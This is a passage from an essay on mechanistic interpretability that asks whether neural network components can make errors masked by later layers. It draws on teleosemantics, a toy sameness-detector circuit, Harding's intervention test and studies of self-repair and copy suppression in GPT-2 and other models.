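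The two theories can disagree about masked errors. Suppose training favoured a unit because it responds to horses, but a quirk in its weights makes it respond to some motorbikes too. A later layer that detects wheels always cancels the signal in those cases. On Neander's theory, the response to a motorbike is an error whatever the later layers do. Millikan's theory makes it depend on what the signal had to correspond to for the later layers to succeed during training. With the wheel detector in place, they succeeded whenever there was a horse or something with wheels. The signal's meaning may therefore have changed to include motorbikes, in which case the response is not an error.

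A follower of Millikan could dispute this conclusion by arguing that the later layers use the signal only because it has led to correct answers about horses, and that they reach correct answers about motorbikes in spite of it. The signal would then still mean "horse".

The owner of a clock that runs five minutes fast can still tell the time by always subtracting five minutes. A guest who doesn't know to do this will get the time wrong, which is a reason to call the clock wrong rather than say that 8:05 on it means eight. Similarly, all the later layers in a transformer read from the residual stream, so one layer may correct a signal while another uses it uncorrected. Such uncorrected use strengthens the case for a masked error, even if the final answer is right.

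Neander (1995) also raises a problem about how to describe a function. Suppose an altered form of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so any of them could be its function. A gate in the sameness detector has a similar chain of effects. It signals whether its pair matches, which helps gate C give the right answer. On (1,1,1,1) in case 1, B₁ has the second effect without the first, since C gives the right answer only because B₁ fails to signal the match.

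David Papineau faced a similar choice in explaining what desires are for. In 1998 he proposed that a part's specific function is its most immediate effect, at the lowest level where the analysis treats the part as a single unit. In the sameness detector, that effect is the gate's own signal. If signalling sameness was what training favoured in B₁, B₁ failed on (1,1,1,1). If we analysed the whole circuit as one unit, we would find no failure on that input.

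### How regular the mismatch is

A rougher test that avoids most of this theory is to check how regularly a component departs from its label and what the rest of the network does when that happens. With both gates labelled "same", the test gives the following results for the three versions of the sameness detector.

| Version | Inputs on which at least one gate departs from the label | Right answers among them | Natural verdict |
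|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 7 of 16 | 1 | Errors, one of them masked |
| Case 2 | 16 of 16 | 16 | Wrong label |
| Case 3 | 7 of 16 | 7, always with an AND unit active | Division of labour |

In case 2, the label "different" would fit the gates on every input, so the label "same" seems to have been the mistake.

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that a mental state can be wrong in the same way all the time. Similarly, a test can be reliable without being valid if it gives people much the same score each time but doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. If objects turn out to have no colours, our experience of colour is always false, but it still helps us find a red car in a car park. A theory of representation should not rule out such consistent error in advance, and Mendelovici argues that theories based on what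 a state tracks make it practically impossible.

The objection is strong for colour, because we can partly tell what the experience represents from how a car looks, apart from what causes the experience. A gate has no such appearance, but another use of its signal could provide a standard for judging it. Suppose someone connects B₁ to a lamp that lights up when B₁ outputs 1, and captions the lamp "first pair matches". In case 2 the caption would be wrong on all 16 inputs, although the circuit's answer would always be right.

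Case 1 looks like error because the same behaviour usually makes the answer wrong.

A pattern similar to Case 3 appears in work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few of its many thousands of features active at once. Kim and colleagues describe a pattern called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, and another feature is active on those exceptions instead. For example, a feature for names of cities might stay inactive on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature is active there, so the two features together still cover every city. Kim and colleagues treat these arbitrary splits as faults of the autoencoder. This adds another possible explanation, that the model and the label are both fine but the method that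 extracted the features divided them badly.

The test can't settle cases where its signs conflict. The earlier gate compares two objects, each with 100 possible values, and gets every pair right except (37,37). If a helper is active only on that pair, the signs conflict, because one exception in 10,000 pairs suggests an error but a dedicated helper suggests division of labour. The test also can't settle cases where compensation is constant but comes from many components that each do something else as well, so that no single one is the helper. It doesn't define how rare a departure must be to count as an error, and researchers can't apply it until someone has chosen a label.

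### What "this neuron tracks horses" claims

Whether a mismatch shows that the neuron or its label is wrong depends on what the label was meant to claim. If the label states a rule without exceptions, that the neuron is active for all horses and nothing else, then a single response to a cow at night makes the label false. If it describes a statistical tendency, that the neuron is usually active for horses and usually inactive otherwise, then the cow is an exception but not a mistake. If it describes the neuron's function, that the neuron is supposed to respond to horses, then the neuron has malfunctioned. Only in this last case has the neuron made an error that the rest of the network could mask.

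Evaluations of labels mostly test whether a component follows a rule or shows a tendency. In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They read each label strictly, as a claim that the neuron was active on all and only the texts the label described. Even the labels given the highest confidence had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role the labels implied.

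### Scoring the labels

More recent labels often score better. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tested labels for the features of several crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For each feature, GPT-4o received the label and 25 tokens with a little context: the 10 that activated the feature most strongly and 15 chosen at random. It had to pick out the tokens that fitted the label. On average, it recognised at least 88% of the strongly activating tokens and rejected at least 88% of the random ones.

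These figures count mismatches but don't show what caused them. If a strongly activating token doesn't fit the label, the label may be too narrow or the feature may have responded wrongly. If a random token does fit, the label may be too broad or the feature may have missed something. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the token. So the disjunction problem arises again for every entry in the results table.

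A label can also score high on a test like this and still have many exceptions in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, both rates are exactly 88%, and the rate for the strongest activations holds for weaker ones too. Out of 10,000 tokens, 100 activate the feature, and 88 of these fit the label. Another 1,188 tokens, 12% of the remaining 9,900, also fit the label. So only 88 of the 1,276 tokens that fit the label, or about 7%, activate the feature.

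The choice of examples can make a test easier still. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model write 40 sentences that should activate a neuron and 40 that should not, with instructions to make the first set literal examples of the label and the second set completely unrelated to it. For a horse neuron, the test might compare sentences about horses with sentences about tax law. This would show whether the label is roughly right, but the test would never include a cow at night. A label can also score well when its neuron has more than one meaning. One neuron in *DUNE* responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and its label still scored 0.93.

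Proteins allow a stricter check, because databases record many facts about them independently of any model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. A typical label named a type of amino acid and the structural or functional context in which the feature responds to it, and the paper scored each part separately. Five labels failed on context, although two of these results were based on only four and seven amino acids. An automated judge had largely been recognising the type of amino acid, so its approval was not independent evidence that the context was correct.

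For most features of language models there is no such database. Kim and colleagues therefore compare labels from three language models using three metrics, and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, while warning that the models may share biases. Their system sorts features into five categories. One is for features with good labels, and two are for features whose labels miss a pattern, either in the wording or in the context. The other two are for features that split a concept arbitrarily and features that respond to a mixture with no coherent pattern. No category covers a feature that has a coherent function but sometimes performs it incorrectly, so a horse detector that also responds to cows at night would have to be classed as well explained, badly explained or noisy.

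Knowing all the true features does not settle what a component is supposed to detect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trains sparse autoencoders on them. It then scores each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the learned feature's activations on which the true feature is present, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the learned feature is active. Researchers can count these errors exactly, but only after the matching has determined which true feature each detector is supposed to detect. If a detector changed so much that it matched another true feature better, it would be scored against that feature instead and might have few errors.

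Known features help to show when an apparent error comes from the measuring instrument. A commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue noted that if an extracted cat feature is also active for raccoons, the model's own cat detector may not be making that mistake, because the extraction may have distorted it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found distortions in the other direction. When artificial inputs combined two known features, the autoencoder's precision stayed close to 1 but its recall fell, because some learned features that were active for one known feature alone became inactive when both were present. In a real model, a researcher could easily mistake this inactivity for the model failing to detect something.

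All these scores concern what activates a component. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also uses what a component does. The method artificially activates a feature inside the part of Gemma 3 that processes images, and a language model describes the effect. The paper then tested how well the descriptions of 1,000 features predicted what activates them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.69, or 0.81 when the method also used the images that activated each feature most. Descriptions based on random directions of equal strength scored 0.44. A feature's effects can therefore be used to predict much, but not all, of what activates it. The scores may fall short of 1 partly because what a producer responds to differs from what consumers use the signal for, though poor descriptions would also lower them.

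Ablation alone does not identify a component's role. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) observes that it also leaves open whether a description of a neuron is correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) finds a similar gap in testing a description by whether the activation can be reconstructed from it. A description can pass this test and still say something false about the activation. If the false statement implies how the model will behave when the activation is changed, researchers can expose it by making that change and checking the model's behaviour.

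## Can an intervention reveal a masked error?

Researchers can also use interventions to look for mistakes in a component's activations. If the activations contain a mistake, correcting it should improve the network's answers. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into an exact test. The test suits inputs that the network answers incorrectly, but masked errors occur only when its answer is correct.

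### Harding's test

Harding splits a network at some layer. The earlier part turns an input into an activation, which the later part turns into an output. A task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as a loss function. The activations represent a property in this task if they carry information about it, if the network uses this information to do the task, and if the activations could misrepresent the property. Geiger and colleagues later adopted these three criteria.

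Harding makes these criteria testable with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular. If a probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. The probe also stands in for the later layers, because researchers can't directly observe what information those layers extract from an activation. It should therefore be a plausible substitute for them, which often means a simple one, and training several probes is safer.

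To test whether a model uses a property, the researcher changes the activation so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties predict roughly what they did before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in an expected way. For example, if a model gave "is" 99% and "are" 1%, and now gives each 50%, it has lost the information about whether the subject is singular. A switch to 99% "was" would not show this, because "was" is also singular.

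The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. An activation misrepresents a property of an input if and only if the output improves, in an expected way, when a researcher changes the activation so that

- every successful and plausible probe for the property predicts something closer to the truth;
- the probes for all other properties predict approximately what they did before.

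Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes an activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If that activation caused the error, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already tried a similar intervention on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They used probes to find where information about singular and plural became corrupted when the model chose the wrong verb form. They then used what they found to steer the model as it processed difficult sentences, and its accuracy rose sharply.

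Changing one property without disturbing other information is hard in practice. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods and found that all of them face a tradeoff between completeness (how fully they change the intended property) and selectivity (how little they disturb the rest).

### Two wrong gates and a right answer

In case 1 of the sameness detector, gate B₁ outputs 1 for (0,0) and 0 for the other three pairs, including (1,1), which also matches. If all pairs are equally frequent, the best possible probe therefore assigns "same" a probability of 1 when B₁ outputs 1 and 1/3 when it outputs 0. On (1,1,1,1), the first pair matches, so correcting B₁ means changing its output from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens to the answer.

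| Change on (1,1,1,1) | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 (right) |
| Correct B₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| Correct B₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Correct both | 1 | 1 | 1 (right) |

No correction improves the answer, so the test finds no misrepresentation. On (1,1,0,0), it does find one, because correcting the same output of B₁ makes a wrong answer right.

If outputs count only as right or wrong, the test can never find a masked error, because an intervention cannot improve an answer that is already right. Harding advises researchers to look for misrepresentation on inputs where the system fails, so masked errors fall outside the test's intended use. But the definition is stated with "if and only if", which implies that whenever the gates' errors cancel, the gates represent their pairs correctly or not at all.

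The requirement to hold other information fixed makes matters worse here, because a researcher who corrects B₁ must leave B₂'s false signal about the second pair unchanged.

The test does better with case 2, where the gates always output the opposite of the expected value. A probe trained on those gates learns that 0 means "same" and is right on every input, so there is nothing to correct. In case 3, correcting a gate on (1,1) has no effect, because the AND unit already outputs 1.

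Because an intervention can't improve an answer that is already right, one can instead test whether it causes an error. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a property is misrepresentable if patching in information from another input predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the current input for one with that property. But this test shows only that a state *could* be wrong. B₁ passes in all three cases because changing the gate's output on (0,0,0,0) can always make the answer wrong.

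Patching is also an unreliable way to correct errors. To correct B₁ on (1,1,1,1), a researcher might copy its output from another input whose first two values are equal. Copying from (0,0,0,0) gives the correct output, 1, but copying from (1,1,0,0) gives 0, the same error. As Harding points out, the method assumes that the network represents the other input correctly.

### Wrong states and states that cause failures

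Harding also gives an informal definition that allows for masked errors. A representation is incorrect if it leads later parts of the network, when they use it in the usual way, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This makes the output worse "typically – though not always".

On this definition, B₁ does misrepresent the first pair of (1,1,1,1). Gate C receives 0 from both gates, and its output indicates that the two pairs are alike. This follows if 0 means "different", because two pairs of unequal bits are alike in that respect, but not if 0 means "not two zeros", because (0,1) and (1,1) both fit that description and are not alike. C therefore uses B₁'s 0 to mean "different", although the bits in the first pair match. In case 3, C uses a 0 from the gate to mean "different" only if the AND unit also outputs 0. The AND unit outputs 1 on (1,1), so nothing later in the circuit processes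 the pair as different, and the gate has made no error.

The informal definition thus separates two cases that the formal test does not. However, it is harder to apply to a trained network, because researchers would have to establish whether the later layers treat an input as having a given property. They could compare the later activations with those on inputs that really have the property, but they would still have to interpret those activations.

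Baker and colleagues distinguish two ideas of misrepresentation that differ in much the same way. On one of them, a representation is information a system *could* use, and a misrepresentation is a mismatch between what one can read from a state and what the task requires. If the task is to detect sameness and a simple decoder reads B₁'s 0 as "different", the decoder is wrong about (1,1) whatever the final answer is, so masked errors are possible. However, the researcher chooses both the task and the decoder, and Baker and colleagues accept that this idea of representation cannot settle disputes about such choices. The state also might not affect anything later in the network.

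If a representation is instead something the system *actually* uses, a misrepresentation is a state that helps cause the system to fail at its task. B₁'s output then misrepresents the first pair on (1,1,0,0) but not on (1,1,1,1), where the system doesn't fail at its task. Harding's formal test gives the same results.

The stricter idea could still allow masked errors if failures inside the network count. Baker and colleagues note that one part of a brain can use another's state without any visible effect on behaviour, as when working memory holds something that never becomes relevant. Similarly, a later layer might respond wrongly to a false signal before another part corrects the mistake. But calling that response wrong requires a standard for what the later layer should have done. The fault could also lie in that layer, since Baker and colleagues describe "misuse" as a separate kind of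 error, in which the system acts wrongly on good information.

### Four ways to change the test

A numerical example shows how one might adapt the test. Suppose head A should add +2 to the logit difference, but on one prompt it adds −1, a shortfall of 3. A later head, K, reads A's output and makes up 70% of the shortfall by adding 2.1. (In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components compensated for about 70% of an ablated component's effect.) Nothing else contributes, so the logit difference is −1 + 2.1 = +1.1 and the network still answers correctly.

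| Intervention | A | K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Correct A and let K respond | +2 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Set K to its value in a correct run, leaving A wrong | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Set K to its value in a correct run and correct A | +2 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Correct A and keep K at its original value | +2 | +2.1 | +4.1 |

The simplest change is to measure the answer's margin. When the researcher corrects A, the answer stays right but the logit difference rises from 1.1 to 2.0. If there are only two possible answers, the right one's probability rises from 75% to 88%. Harding's definition already permits this, because it allows a loss function to measure how good the output is. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference to accuracy for exploring a network, because a component can contribute substantially without turning a wrong answer into a right one.

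This assumes that compensation is incomplete. If K supplied everything that was missing, the total would be +2 before and after the correction. It also assumes that a larger margin comes from a truer state, which isn't always true. Suppose the gates in case 1 output 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, and C computes xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) from their outputs x and y. On (1,1,1,1), both gates output 0.2, and C outputs 0.68. Correcting both to 0.8 leaves C at 0.68. Correcting both to 1 raises C to 1, but only because the signals are stronger.

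A researcher could instead hold the compensator at the value it takes in a correct run. With K held at 0, correcting A raises the total from −1 to +2 and makes the wrong answer right. The same change to the test works in case 1. With B₂ held at 1 on (1,1,1,1), the answer is wrong when B₁ outputs 0 and right when B₁ outputs 1. The test now reveals B₁'s error, and reversing their roles reveals B₂'s.

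To intervene this way, the researcher has to know which part is the compensator and what its correct value is. In case 1, setting B₂ to 1 assumes that B₂ should signal sameness. Anyone who accepts this will probably accept the same about B₁, and could then call B₁'s output an error without intervening.

Identifying the compensator can be difficult too. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how the measured effect of one head depends on the state of the others. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, four backup heads behave much like name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, although one would expect such heads to matter more after the ablation. Another backup head worked against the right answer by 0.36 in the intact network, but in its favour by 0.24 after the ablation. In the same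 way, correcting B₁ helps when B₂ is right and harms when B₂ is wrong.

The measured effect of changing one component also depends on the state of the rest of the network, and no state is neutral. Vaidvanathan and colleagues took pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered so that no name was repeated, and swapped single heads' activations between them. Putting one name mover's altered activation into the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while putting its normal activation into the altered run raised it by 2.58. They conclude that only a search through combinations of components is guaranteed to remove this dependence. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

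Changing only one path makes it unnecessary to find the compensator. Wang and colleagues changed one head while freezing all the others at their values from the original run, so that none could respond to the change. In the example, correcting A while K stays at +2.1 raises the total from 1.1 to 4.1. The increase of 3 equals A's error, and it would be the same if K compensated perfectly. But this works only if the contributions are additive. B₁'s only path leads to C, and correcting B₁ along that path makes the answer wrong.

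Following paths also shows whether K responds to A. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish a part that acts through a later part from one that acts directly while the later part boosts or cancels its effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to show why looking only at the final result is not enough. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an error can trigger its own correction and leave the answer unchanged.

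Mueller therefore recommends measuring some effects on intermediate parts of the network. In the small language model Pythia 70M, a previously identified circuit contained a feature for continuing a sequence of numbers, with nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found a chain from detectors for single numbers, through lists of numbers, to increasing sequences. Harding similarly suggests judging a correction by the next layer's predictions when backup mechanisms might "wash out" its effect later. Right after head A, the running total favours the wrong name, and correcting A makes it favour the right one. But if each layer refines the previous layer's prediction, as Harding says evidence suggests, an early wrong prediction may be an unfinished calculation and not a mistake.

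The remaining option is to test the same part on inputs where the compensator is inactive. In case 1, B₁ receives (1,1) on three inputs where B₂ is right, and correcting B₁ makes the answer right on all three. The researcher can then infer that the same output for (1,1) is also wrong on the input (1,1,1,1). This assumes that the state means the same thing on every input. Yetman's criticism of Harding, whose criteria apply to one task at a time, gives this assumption some support. If a driver has a map of Toronto, this should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one. What a state represents should likewise help explain behaviour across many situations.

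However, suitable inputs may not exist. K is active whenever A is wrong, so A's error never goes uncorrected on an ordinary prompt. An attention head is also rarely in exactly the same state on two prompts, so the researcher must decide which differences matter.

### When two parts share one job

A test for masked errors should not give a positive result when two parts simply divide the work, as the gate and the AND unit arguably do in case 3. Parts whose contributions add up can also divide the work. Suppose head G adds +2 when the right name comes first in a sentence and nothing when it comes second, while head H does the reverse. The total is always +2, and neither head needs correcting.

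Suppose a researcher labels the gate "signals sameness" and G "copies the right name", and treats the AND unit and H as compensators. The table gives the results for the input (1,1,0,0) in case 3 and for a sentence whose right name comes second.

| Change to the test | Gate and AND unit | Heads G and H |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the margin | No change: no error found | Total rises from +2 to +4: false alarm |
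| Hold the supposed compensator at 0 | Wrong answer becomes right: false alarm | Total rises from 0 to +2: false alarm |
| Change one path, freezing the other part | No change: no error found | Total rises from +2 to +4: false alarm |
| Use inputs where the other part is inactive | The gate is right on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0): no error found | G adds +2 as expected: no error found |

Holding the compensator at 0 gives a false positive in both examples. Reversing the roles of the two components would also give false positives, with the AND unit counted as making an error on (0,0) and H counted as making one whenever the right name comes first. Measuring the margin and changing one path give false positives for the two heads because almost any part can raise the total by favouring the right name more strongly. These two tests avoid a false positive in case 3 only because a second 1 doesn't change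 what C receives.

Testing on other inputs is the safest of the four because it finds the error in case 1 and gives no false alarm in either example. But suppose an engineer had specified two sameness gates for case 3, installed the wrong gates and added the AND units to compensate. The gates would then be faulty on (1,1), and this test would miss the fault. No intervention could distinguish this circuit from one designed to use these units together from the start, because the parts and connections are the same.

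## Do trained networks contain errors that are masked?

The gates in case 1 are faulty by design. Whether training leaves similar faults in a real network is an empirical question. Researchers have studied several kinds of compensation, and their findings are easy to mistake for an answer.

Suppose GPT-2 small correctly completes the sentence about Mary and John. If a researcher disables its name movers, other heads may copy "Mary" in their place. Researchers call this self-repair, but here the researcher causes the fault. The network may also still answer "Mary" when a few words of the prompt are misspelled. This is an example of context restoration, and the fault is in the text. A third possibility is that a name mover attends mostly to "John" without any interference, and other heads outweigh it. Only this case is a masked error in the full sense, because the component goes wrong by itself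 during ordinary running.

### Disabling a part

Wang and colleagues found self-repair unexpectedly while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that mentioned three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name to copy. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup name movers, were now copying the right name. They suspected that this was due to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks that don't depend on any particular part.

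Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They gave the model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate this by passing the layer's output alone through the final step that produces the logits, with the rescaling factor fixed at its normal value. The *total effect* is how much the same logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and rerun the later layers.

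For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) had been lowering the preferred token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

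A small effect from ablating an early part of a network doesn't show whether a later part normally cancels the early part's output or only replaces it when it is missing. Suppose the early part outputs x, which is normally u, and the later part adds f to it. If f is always −x, the total is always 0. If f is 0 when x is u, and u when x is 0, the total is u in both conditions. Ablating the early part by setting x to 0 therefore leaves the total unchanged in either case, even though the early part's output was fully cancelled in the first case and produced the entire total in the second.

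### Why repair is partial and noisy

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

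For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated when the head was removed, but on average this self-repair was incomplete. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Just before it computes the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the right token's logit as

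change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss disappears although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with a warning that the figure is rough, that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. It would amplify a wrong answer just as readily, so it is hard to describe as correcting anything.

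Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of a certain head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt, so the amount of repair is bound to vary. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

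Rushing and Nanda also warn that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a meaningless reaction to that state. Two later studies suggest that the response is specific to the part removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random changes of the same size, and found that the compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked every other head by how much more it mattered afterward. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three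 heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensating components are already active in the intact network, counteracting the component that the researcher later removes. In their view, the ablation only ends this opposition, so the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that waits until something fails.

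To test this, they changed a signal gradually instead of removing it. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the strength of the core's signal, λ, to various values. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is midway between its values for the true and the false version of a statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. A component that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

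contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they are counterweights that support the right verdict more as the core's signal weakens. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments on ordinary text.

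This is compatible with some components seeming inactive in the intact network. If a component's own part is +2 and its slope is −2, its contribution is zero when λ is 1 and rises to 2 when λ is 0. Gong and colleagues would call it dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight that happens to be balanced at the normal setting. Both kinds of response can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that had been suppressing the copied word gradually stopped doing so.

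The straight line matters for masked errors because values of λ between −1 and 1 fall within the core's range on real inputs. If the core responded too weakly to some true statement, with no researcher involved, its counterweights should oppose it less and make up part of the shortfall. This is a good reason to expect networks to mask some natural errors. However, a counterweight's response depends on the strength of the signal, not on whether the signal is right, so it would do the same when a weak signal was appropriate, for instance because the statement was doubtful. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, at a single position in the text, so the line may not hold elsewhere.

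### Recovering from a damaged prompt

Language models often answer correctly even when a prompt has missing or misspelt words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how this happens. They trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 attention layers and no MLPs, to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences and checked whether the models still continued them correctly. They also tested five existing language models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on science, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. They damaged these prompts by deleting words, replacing words with function words, shuffling letters or inserting irrelevant sentences.

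To find where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran a damaged prompt and replaced the activations at some positions with those from the undamaged version. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, replacing activations at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them at an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4 the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model gives its answer. The larger models showed the same general pattern, but the shift happened at different depths for different tasks.

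The 10-layer model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After further training on sequences in which half the numbers were damaged, its accuracy did not fall to 50% until 90% were damaged, and its accuracy on undamaged sequences was almost unchanged.

A network can continue an altered sequence correctly without any component making a mistake. If someone changes the 8 in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 to 9, a component that represents a 9 at that position correctly represents the text it received. It is wrong only if its function is to represent the number that should have been there. The network may also be able to work out the continuation from the other numbers, without having to correct anything.

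One of Garg and Beck's results suggests that successful recovery often involves no correction at the answer position. They compared the direction of the activations there with their direction in the undamaged run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the 10-layer model recovered, the similarity stayed at about 0.95 in every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. If the model had first gone wrong and then corrected itself, the similarity would probably have fallen and then risen again. The measure was less informative in the larger models because right and wrong answers often had similar values.

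### A head that suppresses repeated words

Copy suppression is a better candidate for a masked error because it happens on ordinary text in a network that nobody has altered. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Early layers of GPT-2 small copy "love" from the prompt and favour it as the next word. L10H7, an attention head in a later layer, detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes the model more likely to predict "war".

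McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the words and word pieces (tokens) in the vocabulary, predicting a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attended to was among the ten tokens it suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does on ordinary text except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

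L10H7 is also one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which has already appeared in the text. L10H7 therefore lowers that logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit of "Mary" less and the logit difference partly recovers.

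McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from the two negative heads. For each head after the name movers, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. A head whose contribution changes from −2 to −0.5, for example, has supplied 1.5 of the repair. The negative heads supplied 39% of the total. The backup heads work differently, because they raise the logit of whatever they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so ablating the name movers makes the backup heads copy the name more.

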